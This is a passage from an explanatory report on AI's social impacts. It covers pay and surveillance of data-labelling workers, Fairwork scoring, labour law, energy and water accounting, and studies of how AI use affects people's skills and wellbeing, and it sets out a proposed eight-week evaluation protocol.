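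Unpaid time also lowers workers' real hourly pay. In an earlier Fairwork survey of 752 platform workers in 94 countries, people spent about 26.8% of their working time on unpaid tasks such as looking for jobs and taking tests, according to Outsource Accelerator, an outsourcing news site. At that share, someone who earns $10 for each paid hour makes $7.32 for each hour worked.

Surveillance can affect both well-paid and badly paid workers. On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria against Scale AI, which runs the data-work platform Outlier. Outlier has 900,000 workers, according to Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026). Noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers follow people as they work and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Reuters report,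 *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the recorded data could be turned into a video of a whole work session. These are still allegations, and Scale AI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

### How Fairwork scores an employer

Fairwork scores companies out of ten on questions like these. Each of its five principles is worth two points, and a company can earn the second point for a principle only if it has earned the first.

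Fairwork (2025) describes its procedure in a report on Sama:

1. **Desk research.** Researchers collect public information about the company and decide what to ask.
2. **Evidence from managers.** Managers explain their practices and supply documents such as contracts and policies.
3. **Evidence from workers.** Researchers interview workers confidentially for about an hour and pay them more than the local living wage for their time.
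4. **Scoring.** The team assigns preliminary scores. Outside reviewers score an anonymous summary independently, and the two groups then agree on a provisional result.
5. **Company response.** The company can submit more evidence or change its practices before Fairwork settles the final score.

Fairwork followed the same procedure for Appen's site in Cavite, Philippines, and added a survey and a site visit. The results below combine the Sama and Appen reports (both Fairwork, 2025).

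| Principle | First point | Second point | Sama | Appen, Cavite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Local minimum wage for all hours | Local living wage | 1 | 1 |
| Conditions | Safe working conditions | Paid leave and a safety net | 1 | 0 |
| Contracts | Decent contracts | Secure employment | 1 | 0 |
| Management | Fair treatment | Data management, explanations and appeals | 0 | 2 |
| Representation | Freedom of association and a voice for workers | Democratic governance | 0 | 1 |
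| **Total** | | | **3** | **4** |

A zero means that Fairwork lacked enough evidence to award the point, not that it proved a violation. The quality of the evidence differed between the two companies. Appen let researchers visit and helped them circulate a survey, which 129 of about 1,400 workers completed, and Fairwork interviewed 14 people there. Sama refused access to its sites and did not approve a company-wide survey, so Fairwork found 32 interviewees through unions, its own contacts and social media. Workers who volunteered at either company may have been unusually unhappy or unusually willing to take a risk.

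Both companies paid more than the legal minimum. Sama's lowest salary in Kenya was 30,805 shillings a month, or about $238, and Appen paid about $278 a month before tax. Fairwork awarded neither company its living-wage point, and both disagreed with Fairwork about how to calculate a living wage. Sama left workers' dependants out of food costs. Appen's managers argued that the local living-wage figure should apply to a family's combined income, not to each earner. When a company claims to pay a living wage, an auditor should therefore ask which benchmark it used and how many people it expects one wage to support.

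In the survey at Appen, only 5% of respondents never worried about covering their living costs, while 57% worried always or most of the time. Moderators there also said the images affected them outside work. One wrote that "the harm appears in dreams, normal conversation, [and] chores". Appen introduced counselling, ten extra days of paid leave and a tool that blurs images, but its managers acknowledged that moderators still have to remove the blur when they can't judge an image otherwise.

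The fall in Sama's total from 5 in 2023 to 3 in 2025 doesn't show that conditions got worse, because Fairwork changed what it counted. In 2023, it gave credit for promises. In 2025, it counted only existing policies and practices, or promises that had led to real improvements, and it could not confirm that Sama had kept seven of its 24 earlier commitments. The stricter rule still gives some credit for written policies. Workers reported unpaid overtime, Sama rewrote its overtime policy during the assessment, and Fairwork accepted the new policy as sufficient for the minimum-wage point.

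Fairwork rates employers rather than models, so someone evaluating a model needs to know which suppliers and sites contributed to it before a Fairwork score is useful. Its Appen score, for example, covers one site with about 1,400 workers, while Appen claims more than a million freelancers elsewhere. Fairwork has also begun to assess firms with scattered workforces, such as Tinkogroup, an Estonian company that uses remote contractors (Fairwork (2026)). It rates online labour platforms separately, and its *Cloudwork Report 2025* (2025) covers 16 of them.

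### Standards for platforms and for buyers

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, proposed 18 criteria for fairer microwork in a 2018 report on platforms that split jobs into small online tasks. An auditor can turn them into yes-or-no questions. Does the platform pay at least the minimum wage where the worker lives? Can workers contest non-payment and bad ratings? Do they learn who the client is and what the work is for? Does the platform mark tasks that may be psychologically stressful? By Katya's account, Mercor would fail the question about the client.

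The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits that includes OpenAI, wrote sourcing guidelines for teams that buy data work, organized by project stage. Under the guidelines, a team chooses a payment model that gives every worker more than the local living wage, runs a pilot, selects suitable workers, tests its instructions, and sets up a regular way for workers to ask questions. The pilot is especially useful when workers are paid per task. If a team pays $0.50 a task and expects each to take three minutes, workers should earn $10 an hour. If the pilot shows that a task takes six minutes, they would earn only $5 an hour, and the team can raise the price before hundreds of people start.

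Neither set of standards shows the public what a particular developer does. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they disclose. An earlier edition covered whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is broader and covers disclosure of how a developer's data workers are paid, where they are and what protections they have, for its five largest sources of new human-made data.

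Two team members score each of the 100 indicators separately, and in 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the scores. Companies then see the draft and can add information. The average total fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the team had also changed the indicators and raised the standard for several.

The labour indicator is one of twelve on how developers acquire data. IBM met all twelve. OpenAI met one, and Midjourney, Mistral and xAI met none, so those three disclosed too little about data workers to earn the labour point. A company can earn the point without treating data workers well, or even having any. In 2024, several companies improved their labour disclosure by stating that they used none.

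### What the law requires

On 12 June 2026, the ILO's annual conference adopted Convention No. 193 on decent work in the platform economy. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) gives the vote as 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The convention covers pay, safety, social security and management by algorithm. It applies to all platform workers, whether or not they are legally employees, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026). Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the kinds of work the convention covers.

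The convention binds only countries that ratify it. It also covers work organised through platforms, so it fits Outlier's freelancers better than it fits the salaried staff at Sama's offices in Nairobi or Appen's site in Cavite.

Two EU directives partly address data workers' conditions. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. It makes it easier for platform workers to claim employee status and limits automated monitoring, but it protects only people who work in the EU, which excludes labellers in countries such as Kenya. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive can also cover workers abroad, because it requires companies to look for human rights abuses in their supply chains. The EU has since narrowed it to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with that turnover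 inside the EU. They must comply from July 2029. Until then, most information about suppliers will depend on what developers choose to publish or customers demand.

### A minimum disclosure

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* says that outsiders lack information such as how many labellers from which countries worked on which tasks. The table includes this information and the facts that proved decisive or disputed in the cases above. A developer would fill it in for each model, and for each supplier that did a substantial share of the work.

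| Item | What to report | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Number of workers in each country, with the names of suppliers and subcontractors | Supplier contracts and payroll totals |
| Tasks | Number of workers on each type of task | Project instructions and work logs |
| Pay | Median and lowest-tenth pay per hour worked, beside the local minimum and a named living-wage benchmark | Payslips divided by logged hours |
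| Hours | Typical and longest weeks, unpaid waiting and training, contract length and notice of cancellation | Log-in records compared with workers' accounts |
| Disturbing material | Number of people exposed, type of material, items and hours per shift, and the right to refuse | Labelling software records |
| Support | Type of counselling, share of exposed workers who used it, and support after they leave | Anonymous attendance totals and confidential interviews |

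The lowest-tenth pay figure matters because the mean and the median can both hide low pay. If 90 people earn $5 an hour and 10 lawyers earn $400, the mean is $44.50 and the median is $5. If 45 people earn $5 and 55 earn $400, the median is $400, and only the lowest-tenth figure shows that some people earn $5.

Most of this information already exists in invoices, payrolls and software logs. Interviews are still necessary because logs don't record threats, or overtime that managers told workers not to enter. Publishing figures for very small groups could expose individual workers, so a developer should merge those groups before publishing.

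### Energy and water as a contrast

Energy and water use are easier to measure than working conditions because meters record them in standard units, while workers may be afraid to describe their conditions. Workers at Sama, for example, told Fairwork that they feared losing their jobs if they spoke up. Most developers publish little about either resource use or working conditions.

The calculation starts with the electricity that the computing equipment uses. Data centres also need power for cooling and other overheads, which engineers express as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of the whole building's electricity to the equipment's. Then:

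building's electricity = equipment's electricity × PUE

emissions = building's electricity × emissions per kilowatt-hour

water = water for cooling + (building's electricity × water used to generate each kilowatt-hour)

Suppose the equipment for a training run uses 1 million kilowatt-hours and the PUE is 1.2. The building then uses 1.2 million kilowatt-hours. At 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the run causes 480 tonnes of emissions. If cooling takes 1 million litres of water and power stations use 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, electricity generation adds 2.4 million litres, for a total of 3.4 million. A developer that counted only its cooling water would report less than a third of the total.

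The choice of emissions factor can change a figure even more. Wan and colleagues quote Meta's disclosure for training Llama 4, which gives 1,999 tons of "location-based" emissions and 0 tons of "market-based" emissions. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the grids that supplied the electricity. The market-based method accounts for the clean energy a company buys, and Meta says it matches all its electricity use with such purchases. The location-based figure is more useful for judging the load on local grids. Neither figure covers the electricity the model uses after release.

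Google's August 2025 disclosure covers that later stage. Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, counting the AI chips, the other processors and memory, machines kept idle in case demand rises, and the building's overheads. When it counted only the active AI chips, it got 0.10 watt-hours. The fuller figure is 2.4 times as large, and it still leaves out training, the internet connection and the user's own device.

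Google also reported 0.26 millilitres of water for that prompt. A month earlier, the French developer Mistral had reported 45 millilitres for a 400-token answer, roughly a page of text. Mistral's figure is about 170 times as large, but this is weak evidence of which model is more efficient, because the companies counted different things. Google counted water that its data centres consumed, while Mistral used a life-cycle analysis, which also counts water used elsewhere, such as in generating electricity. The answers may also have differed in length. Comparing such figures requires first listing what each one includes.

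Pay figures, like energy figures, depend on where the measurement boundary is drawn. OpenAI was invoiced $12.50 for each hour worked by Sama's workers, whose payslips showed under $2 an hour. An analyst can usually convert an energy figure from one boundary to another using published factors, but doing the same for pay requires private payrolls and an honest record of unpaid time.

### Is this a matter for labour law?

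Critics can fairly object that wages and overtime are not properties of a model. Labour inspectors, unlike AI evaluators, can enter workplaces and impose penalties. A safety team that reviews data workers' contracts in Cavite has less time to test models for cyberattack risks. If a single score combined working conditions with model safety, a developer could offset a dangerous model's poor safety result by paying workers well.

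The objection is right about enforcement and combined scores, but it is weaker as a reason for developers to disclose nothing. A country's labour law generally applies only within its borders, while a developer in San Francisco can buy labels from several countries at once. Governments may also limit the law's reach. Fairwork reports that a bill before Kenya's parliament could reduce outsourcing firms' liability for labour and human rights violations, and 35 workers have gone to court to challenge it. Lawful pay can also leave people short of money, as most of the Appen respondents reported.

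Developers also influence conditions directly by choosing the price, the deadline and the material that workers have to read. An inspector in Nairobi can examine Sama's payroll but may have no power over the budget that a client set in California.

In practice, a procurement or human rights team should do this work and publish its findings next to the model evaluation, without combining the two into one score. The team has to start long before the model's release. Sama delivered its last labels to OpenAI in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and by then most of the labellers had moved to other projects or lost their jobs.

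## Measuring skill loss

Nobody keeps a record of what people can do without AI, as payslips do for pay and meters do for electricity use, so evaluators have to test them. They should let people use the AI tool for a period, take it away, test them, and compare their results with those of similar people who never had it.

The comparison group is easy to leave out. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes people who solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. Their unaided scores rose, but they had also practiced more by then, and they might have improved further without the AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study in which people's accuracy on new items, measured just after they used AI, declined over several weeks. That study had no group working without AI over the same weeks, so something other than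 AI may have caused the decline.

Usage records cannot replace the test. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) argues that they show people applying expertise they already have, but not whether users are becoming able to do the task on their own. When a lawyer asks for a contract clause, the log looks the same whether she is saving time on something she mastered years ago or skipping the practice that would have taught her.

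### Why scores earned with AI mislead

The clearest demonstration is a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). According to PsyPost, it took place in about fifty classes in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute maths sessions. One group practised as usual, another had a chatbot built on GPT-4 that would supply answers, and a third had a tutor built on the same model but instructed to give hints. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

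| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The percentages are relative to the scores of pupils without AI. If those pupils had averaged 30 out of 100 in both the practice and the exam, the chatbot group would have averaged about 44 in the practice and 25 in the exam. A school that chose the chatbot based only on the practice scores would have left its pupils worse at maths.

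The practice scores were misleading for the tutor group as well. Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that this group did not do significantly better in the exam than pupils who had no AI, even though its practice scores more than doubled. The trial covered one school and four sessions with an early model, so the 17% figure is not an estimate for education in general.

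The logic-puzzle study found a similar bias. It predicted each person's final unaided score from their score in the middle phase, when AI was available. The prediction was too high by 0.22 on the study's scale for people who had used AI, and too low by 0.15 for people who had not. Participants chose whether to ask for help, so part of the difference may come from existing differences between those who asked and those who didn't.

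### Losing a skill, never learning it, and no longer checking

An experienced doctor who gets worse at spotting tumours has lost a skill. A before-and-after test would show no decline in a trainee who never learned to spot them, because the trainee had no skill to lose. An unaided test may also miss a different problem, in which a doctor can still spot tumours but now approves whatever the software marks.

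| Problem | Whom to test | How to test them |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill | Experienced people | Without AI, before they get the tool and again after months of use |
| Never learning it | Learners | Without AI, after training with the tool or without it |
| No longer checking | Anyone who approves AI output | With AI, on work that contains known errors |

Tsipursky describes an experiment with 758 consultants on checking AI output. On 18 tasks within the AI's abilities, consultants with access to it did more work, faster and to a higher standard. On another task, chosen because the AI would get it wrong, they were 19% less likely to reach the right answer than colleagues working alone. They had not used the AI long enough to lose their professional skills. Testing them without it would have missed this failure, because they would not have received the bad advice.

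### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people who were still learning. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on concepts, reading code and finding faults, without using AI.

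The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Shen and Tamkin report the gap as 17%, and Anthropic, where they did the research, gives averages of 50% and 67%. The gap was large, at 0.74 standard deviations, the usual unit for comparing such effects. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was widest on finding faults, the skill programmers need most when checking AI-written code. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and fixing those errors probably taught them how the library works.

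Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| What the programmer did | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had the AI repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
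| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so the better programmers may simply have asked better questions. People who retyped the AI's code by hand scored no higher than people who pasted it, which suggests that thought matters more than time spent.

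Participants in a test like this may use AI even when told not to. In pilot studies on the first recruitment site, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin moved to another site and checked screen recordings. Otherwise, the no-AI group would have included AI users, and the effect would have looked smaller.

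The experiment lasted about an hour, and none of the participants needed Trio for their job. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to do more harm than the chat assistant used here, because agents leave the programmer less to do. That is plausible, but the experiment did not include agents, so it did not test this.

### How a design flaw can inflate the loss

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger and shorter experiments, with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, with or without an AI that already had the solutions, then did three more alone. The AI group solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for the control group.

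Part of that gap came from a design mistake. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to remove people who could not do fractions. But participants with AI could pass by copying the AI's answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so more of the weak participants stayed in the AI group.

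In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues used an unaided test at the start to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples that disappeared when the AI group lost access to the AI, in case the sudden change was distracting. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, with the AI group at 71% and the control group at 77%, but was still statistically significant. The AI group also skipped more problems, but in this experiment that difference could have been due to chance.

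The session took about 15 minutes, which is too short for anyone to forget how to add fractions, and payment did not depend on correct answers. The result is therefore better evidence of reduced effort or less practice just after an AI has been answering for people than of skill loss.

### Colonoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from a Polish study that Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The researchers measured how often doctors working without the software found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

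The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided procedures in the three months before four centres introduced AI. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 unaided procedures. The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and suggested that over-reliance was part of the cause.

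The researchers tested doctors without the tool, in real patients, on an outcome that matters, but they had no comparison group of centres that went without AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections. The patients seen before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had become less skilled. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) noted that the total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may miss more.

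A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
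| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had AI was statistically significant. When Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, they found that almost none of that rise remained after the AI was taken away.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the software, and doctors who pay little attention to a tool are unlikely to depend on it.

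The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a loss. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp extends down to 0.76 times the original odds. From a starting rate of 28.3%, that would mean a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. A third study found that unaided detection held steady over three years, and an editorial on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring. However, the doctors also gained three years of experience, which could have hidden a loss. Deskilling among colonoscopists is therefore possible but unproven. Hospitals could settle the question by introducing AI at randomly chosen centres first and comparing unaided detection there with unaided detection at the centres still waiting for it.

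### Essays and brain activity

The MIT essay study has had far more publicity than its evidence supports. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or with no tools, in three sessions over four months. According to The Decoder, participants were mostly college students and had 20 minutes for each essay. Sensors on the scalp measured how closely activity in different parts of the brain was linked. The links were weakest in the chatbot group, whose members also struggled to quote from their own essays.

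Those three sessions show that people engage less with an essay while software writes it. They do not test skill, because the chatbot users had the chatbot throughout. Chatbot users wrote without it only in the fourth session, which had 18 participants, some of whom were switching to the chatbot instead. The former chatbot users still showed weaker brain connectivity in some frequency bands.

In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that this kind of analysis needs about 159 participants. They also find that the study's results section and discussion contradict each other about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. The brain analysis involved up to 1,000 statistical tests, and the preprint does not make clear how the researchers corrected for this. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests of effects that don't exist would produce about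 50 false positives.

Even if the statistics are sound, familiarity may have changed participants' brain activity in the fourth session, because they wrote on topics they had already covered. Weaker connectivity can also reflect lower motivation or a different strategy. To find out whether people have become worse writers, an evaluator should have them write without help and ask teachers to mark the essays blind.

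### Workers who kept their gains

AI can also leave people more skilled. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an assistant that suggested replies during live chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and new and less skilled agents gained the most.

Unplanned outages of the assistant let the researchers measure how agents performed without it. During an outage, agents who had used it for only a month handled chats hardly any faster than they had before getting it, but those who had used it for three months were faster. The improvement was concentrated among agents who had followed its suggestions closely.

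Outages were rare and did not happen at random, so the chats during them may have been unusual. The researchers could measure only how long those chats took, not whether the agent solved the problem. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that AI erodes skill.

A tool can improve people's work while leaving their own skills roughly unchanged. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a trial in which almost 1,000 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group attempted data-science tasks, and those with AI did better. Shen and Tamkin note that the extra ability did not last once the consultants lost access. That result would suit a firm that needed the analysis, but not one that thought it was training data scientists.

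### What separates good outcomes from bad ones

The evidence is strongest on whether the tool gives hints or answers, because Bastani and colleagues assigned hints or answers at random. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern among people who chose for themselves. In their second experiment, participants who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The participants who asked for hints and those who asked for answers had done about equally well at the start, but they may have differed in motivation.

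Experience has a less consistent effect. Inexperienced support agents and colonoscopists got the most help from AI, but the Turkish pupils were also beginners, and the open chatbot set them back. Beginners can learn more from a good example, but they can also miss more by skipping practice. Experts may gain little while using the tool, and some measures of quality fell slightly among the most skilled support agents.

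Whether the person still makes an effort seems to explain more. Programmers who relied on the AI to write or fix their code, without working to understand it, scored below 40% on the quiz. But the support agents who followed the AI most closely learned the most. One difference is that a suggested reply is itself an example of what a good agent would write, and the agent then sees how the customer responds, whereas the answer to a fraction problem does not show how to solve the next one. Tsipursky offers a similar explanation based on feedback, but notes that no randomized study has compared these mechanisms.

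Fan proposes an experiment to measure skill loss. Participants would consent to share their usage records and take independent tests. Researchers would vary whether the AI gave answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of the person's own work.

### The precedent of the cockpit

Airlines faced skill loss from automation decades before chatbots. Autopilots made flying safer and left pilots with less to do by hand. In 2013, US regulators urged airlines to have crews fly manually more often because automation had eroded their skills (Trattner, 2026, *AI Didn’t Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking*).

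The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows why a skill that pilots rarely use can matter. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic at night, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to take over without warning, in conditions the automation could not handle. They put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover, and all 228 people on board died.

Regulators responded by asking pilots to practice flying manually on a regular basis, and nobody proposed removing autopilots. A hospital could similarly schedule some colonoscopies without AI, which would also give it a continuous record of how well its doctors detect polyps unaided. Pilots already take regular simulator tests. Few other professions have an equivalent, so a decline in skill among accountants or programmers could go unnoticed for longer.

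### Is a lost skill harmless if the tool is always there?

Few people regret that they can no longer do long division quickly. One could argue that a doctor or programmer who works well with AI has likewise lost nothing that matters, and that testing them without AI measures a situation that never occurs. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* partly supports this argument, concluding that people with AI are often more capable than people alone and that evidence from earlier technologies gives reason to doubt a general decline in ability.

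For a skill like adenoma detection, an evaluator can test the argument with arithmetic. Let u be the detection rate before the tool arrived, u′ the unaided rate afterwards, a the rate with the tool, and s the share of procedures in which the tool is available. The average rate afterwards is s × a + (1 − s) × u′. It is higher than u when:

s > (u − u′) ÷ (a − u′)

If the Polish figures are accurate (u = 28.4%, u′ = 22.4%) and AI raises detection to 32%, the hospital's average detection rate will be higher than its original 28.4% if it uses AI in more than 62.5% of procedures. If AI is available 99% of the time, the average is 31.9%, and the lost skill has little effect. But if AI does not raise detection, as one randomised trial of this kind of software found, the hospital can match its original rate only by using AI in every procedure.

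The calculation treats every failure as equally bad. This is reasonable when outages are scattered and the work can wait, as when patients can come back another day or a firm can delay its accounts until the software is back. It is not reasonable for surgery, flying a plane, or running a power grid during a cyberattack, where the work can't be paused and the tool may fail just when an error would do the most harm.

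Errors that only a skilled person would notice are a more serious problem, because they can happen while the tool is working normally. Calculators rarely give a wrong total, and a rough estimate will expose a large error. But a plausible legal argument built on a misread precedent looks fine to anyone who hasn't learned to read precedents. Better AI makes such errors rarer, but it also makes people worse at catching them. Trattner gives the example of an editor who reads AI summaries for a month without finding a mistake and stops expecting one.

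The argument also tends to cover only people who are already trained. A senior programmer can hand routine debugging to AI and still judge the result because she spent years doing it herself. Her trainee may never get that practice. If firms need people who can supervise AI in 2040, someone has to learn the work by doing it now, even where AI would do it faster. If too few people learn it, the harm falls on future employers and customers, so a firm deciding how to use AI today has little reason to take it into account.

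People can safely lose a skill if mistakes in it do little harm and are easy to see, and if nobody needs the skill to learn something harder. The case for accepting the loss is weakest for fault-finding and diagnosis, so it is worth testing how well people do these tasks without AI.

### An eight-week protocol

To test whether a coding assistant makes a firm's junior programmers worse at finding bugs, an evaluator could compare a group without AI, a group with the ordinary product, and a group with the same product set to give hints.

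| Week | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Tests everyone without AI, then assigns each person to a group at random |
| 2–6 | Sets the same work each week for all three groups and logs how they use the tools |
| 7 | Removes the tools and tests everyone on new problems |
| 8 | Repeats the unaided test after a week without AI, then has everyone review AI-written code that contains known errors |

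The second unaided test shows whether a loss fades within a week, a question the two colonoscopy studies left open. The review at the end measures checking, so the evaluator should report its results separately.

The number of people needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance threshold, each group needs about 15.7 ÷ d² people. That is about 29 per group for a gap as large as Shen and Tamkin's, and about 390 for a gap of 0.2, like that in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. The evaluator can reduce these numbers by using first-week test scores to adjust for earlier differences between people. If those scores correlate at 0.7 with later scores, the study needs only 51% as many people. Detecting a difference of 0.3 would then take about 90 people per group, which means recruiting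 roughly 315 in total if 15% drop out.

Several details from the earlier experiments belong in the plan:

- **Supervise the tests.** Record screens or hold the tests in person, because people in the no-AI group will otherwise use AI.
- **Exclude people only on the first-week test.** Any rule based on assisted work keeps weaker people in the AI groups.
- **Pay for correct answers.** Otherwise a lack of effort can look like a lack of skill.
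- **Ask for an explanation.** *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a test in which people had to tell their boss the root cause of a problem they had just worked on, without AI.
- **Keep everyone in their assigned group for the analysis.** People who hardly touch the tool still count as having had it.

The firm should decide before week 1 how large a skill loss would change its plans. It should then look at the whole confidence interval, because a result that is "not significant" may still be consistent with a loss that large. A benchmark that scores whether a model teaches or just gives answers could help the firm choose which tool to test, but it would not measure what the programmers learned.

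An eight-week study can detect people failing to learn a skill, but it is probably too short to detect experts losing skills they have practised for twenty years. Assigned tasks also differ from a real job, where people choose when to use AI and colleagues correct their mistakes. The evaluator will miss effects on any skill that nobody thought to test.

Measuring slow skill loss requires records that cover years. *PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests. The analysis had no comparison group, so it is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial, but it covers a much longer period than an eight-week trial. Professions that already hold supervised exams could look for the same pattern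 by repeating some questions every year and not allowing AI.

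## Measuring what months of use do to people

A supervised exam can detect a slow loss of skill, but to find out how regular chatbot use affects people's moods and friendships, researchers have to ask them several times. They again need a comparison group, because without one they could not tell whether the invented programmer who talked to his assistant most evenings was already lonely.

### How to run such a trial

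The evaluator has to choose the comparison group first, because it decides which question the trial can answer.

| What the comparison group gets | What the trial measures |
|---|---|
| Another version of the same chatbot | The effect of one design choice, such as warmth |
| No chatbot | The effect of starting to use one |
| Their usual chatbot, while the others give it up | The effect of the use people already make of it |
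| A person to talk to | Whether the chatbot does as much good as human company |

A computer then assigns people to groups at random, so that each group has about the same share of people who were already lonely. Everyone answers the same questionnaires before the trial, at intervals during it and at the end. Most trials use validated questionnaires, which earlier researchers have checked against other evidence of the same trait. On the eight-question UCLA scale, for instance, people answer questions about feelings of isolation, and researchers average the answers into a loneliness score from 1 to 4.

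Usage logs show how much each person used the chatbot, and whether anyone who was supposed to go without it used it anyway. Another survey some weeks after the trial shows whether a change lasted. The researchers should also state publicly in advance which outcomes are their main ones, so that they cannot pick out false positives from a long list of tests.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a pair of studies in March and April 2025, a randomised trial and an analysis of real conversations. In the trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely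 chosen). The 981 people who finished exchanged more than 300,000 messages.

The first two columns of results below compare randomly assigned groups. The last column shows a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk.

| Outcome and scale | Engaging voice, compared with text | Personal topics, compared with free choice | One standard deviation more daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
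| Socialising with people (0–5) | +0.03, not significant | None reported | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1–5) | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

All of these differences are small. The voice results are also a little less secure than randomised results usually are, because the figures in the table adjust for how long people used the chatbot each day. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes and people with text 4.35. Someone who chooses to spend ten minutes with a plain text chatbot may differ from someone who spends ten minutes with a lively voice, so the adjustment can bring back the kind of bias that randomising removes. The advantages of voice also faded among people who used it longer each day.

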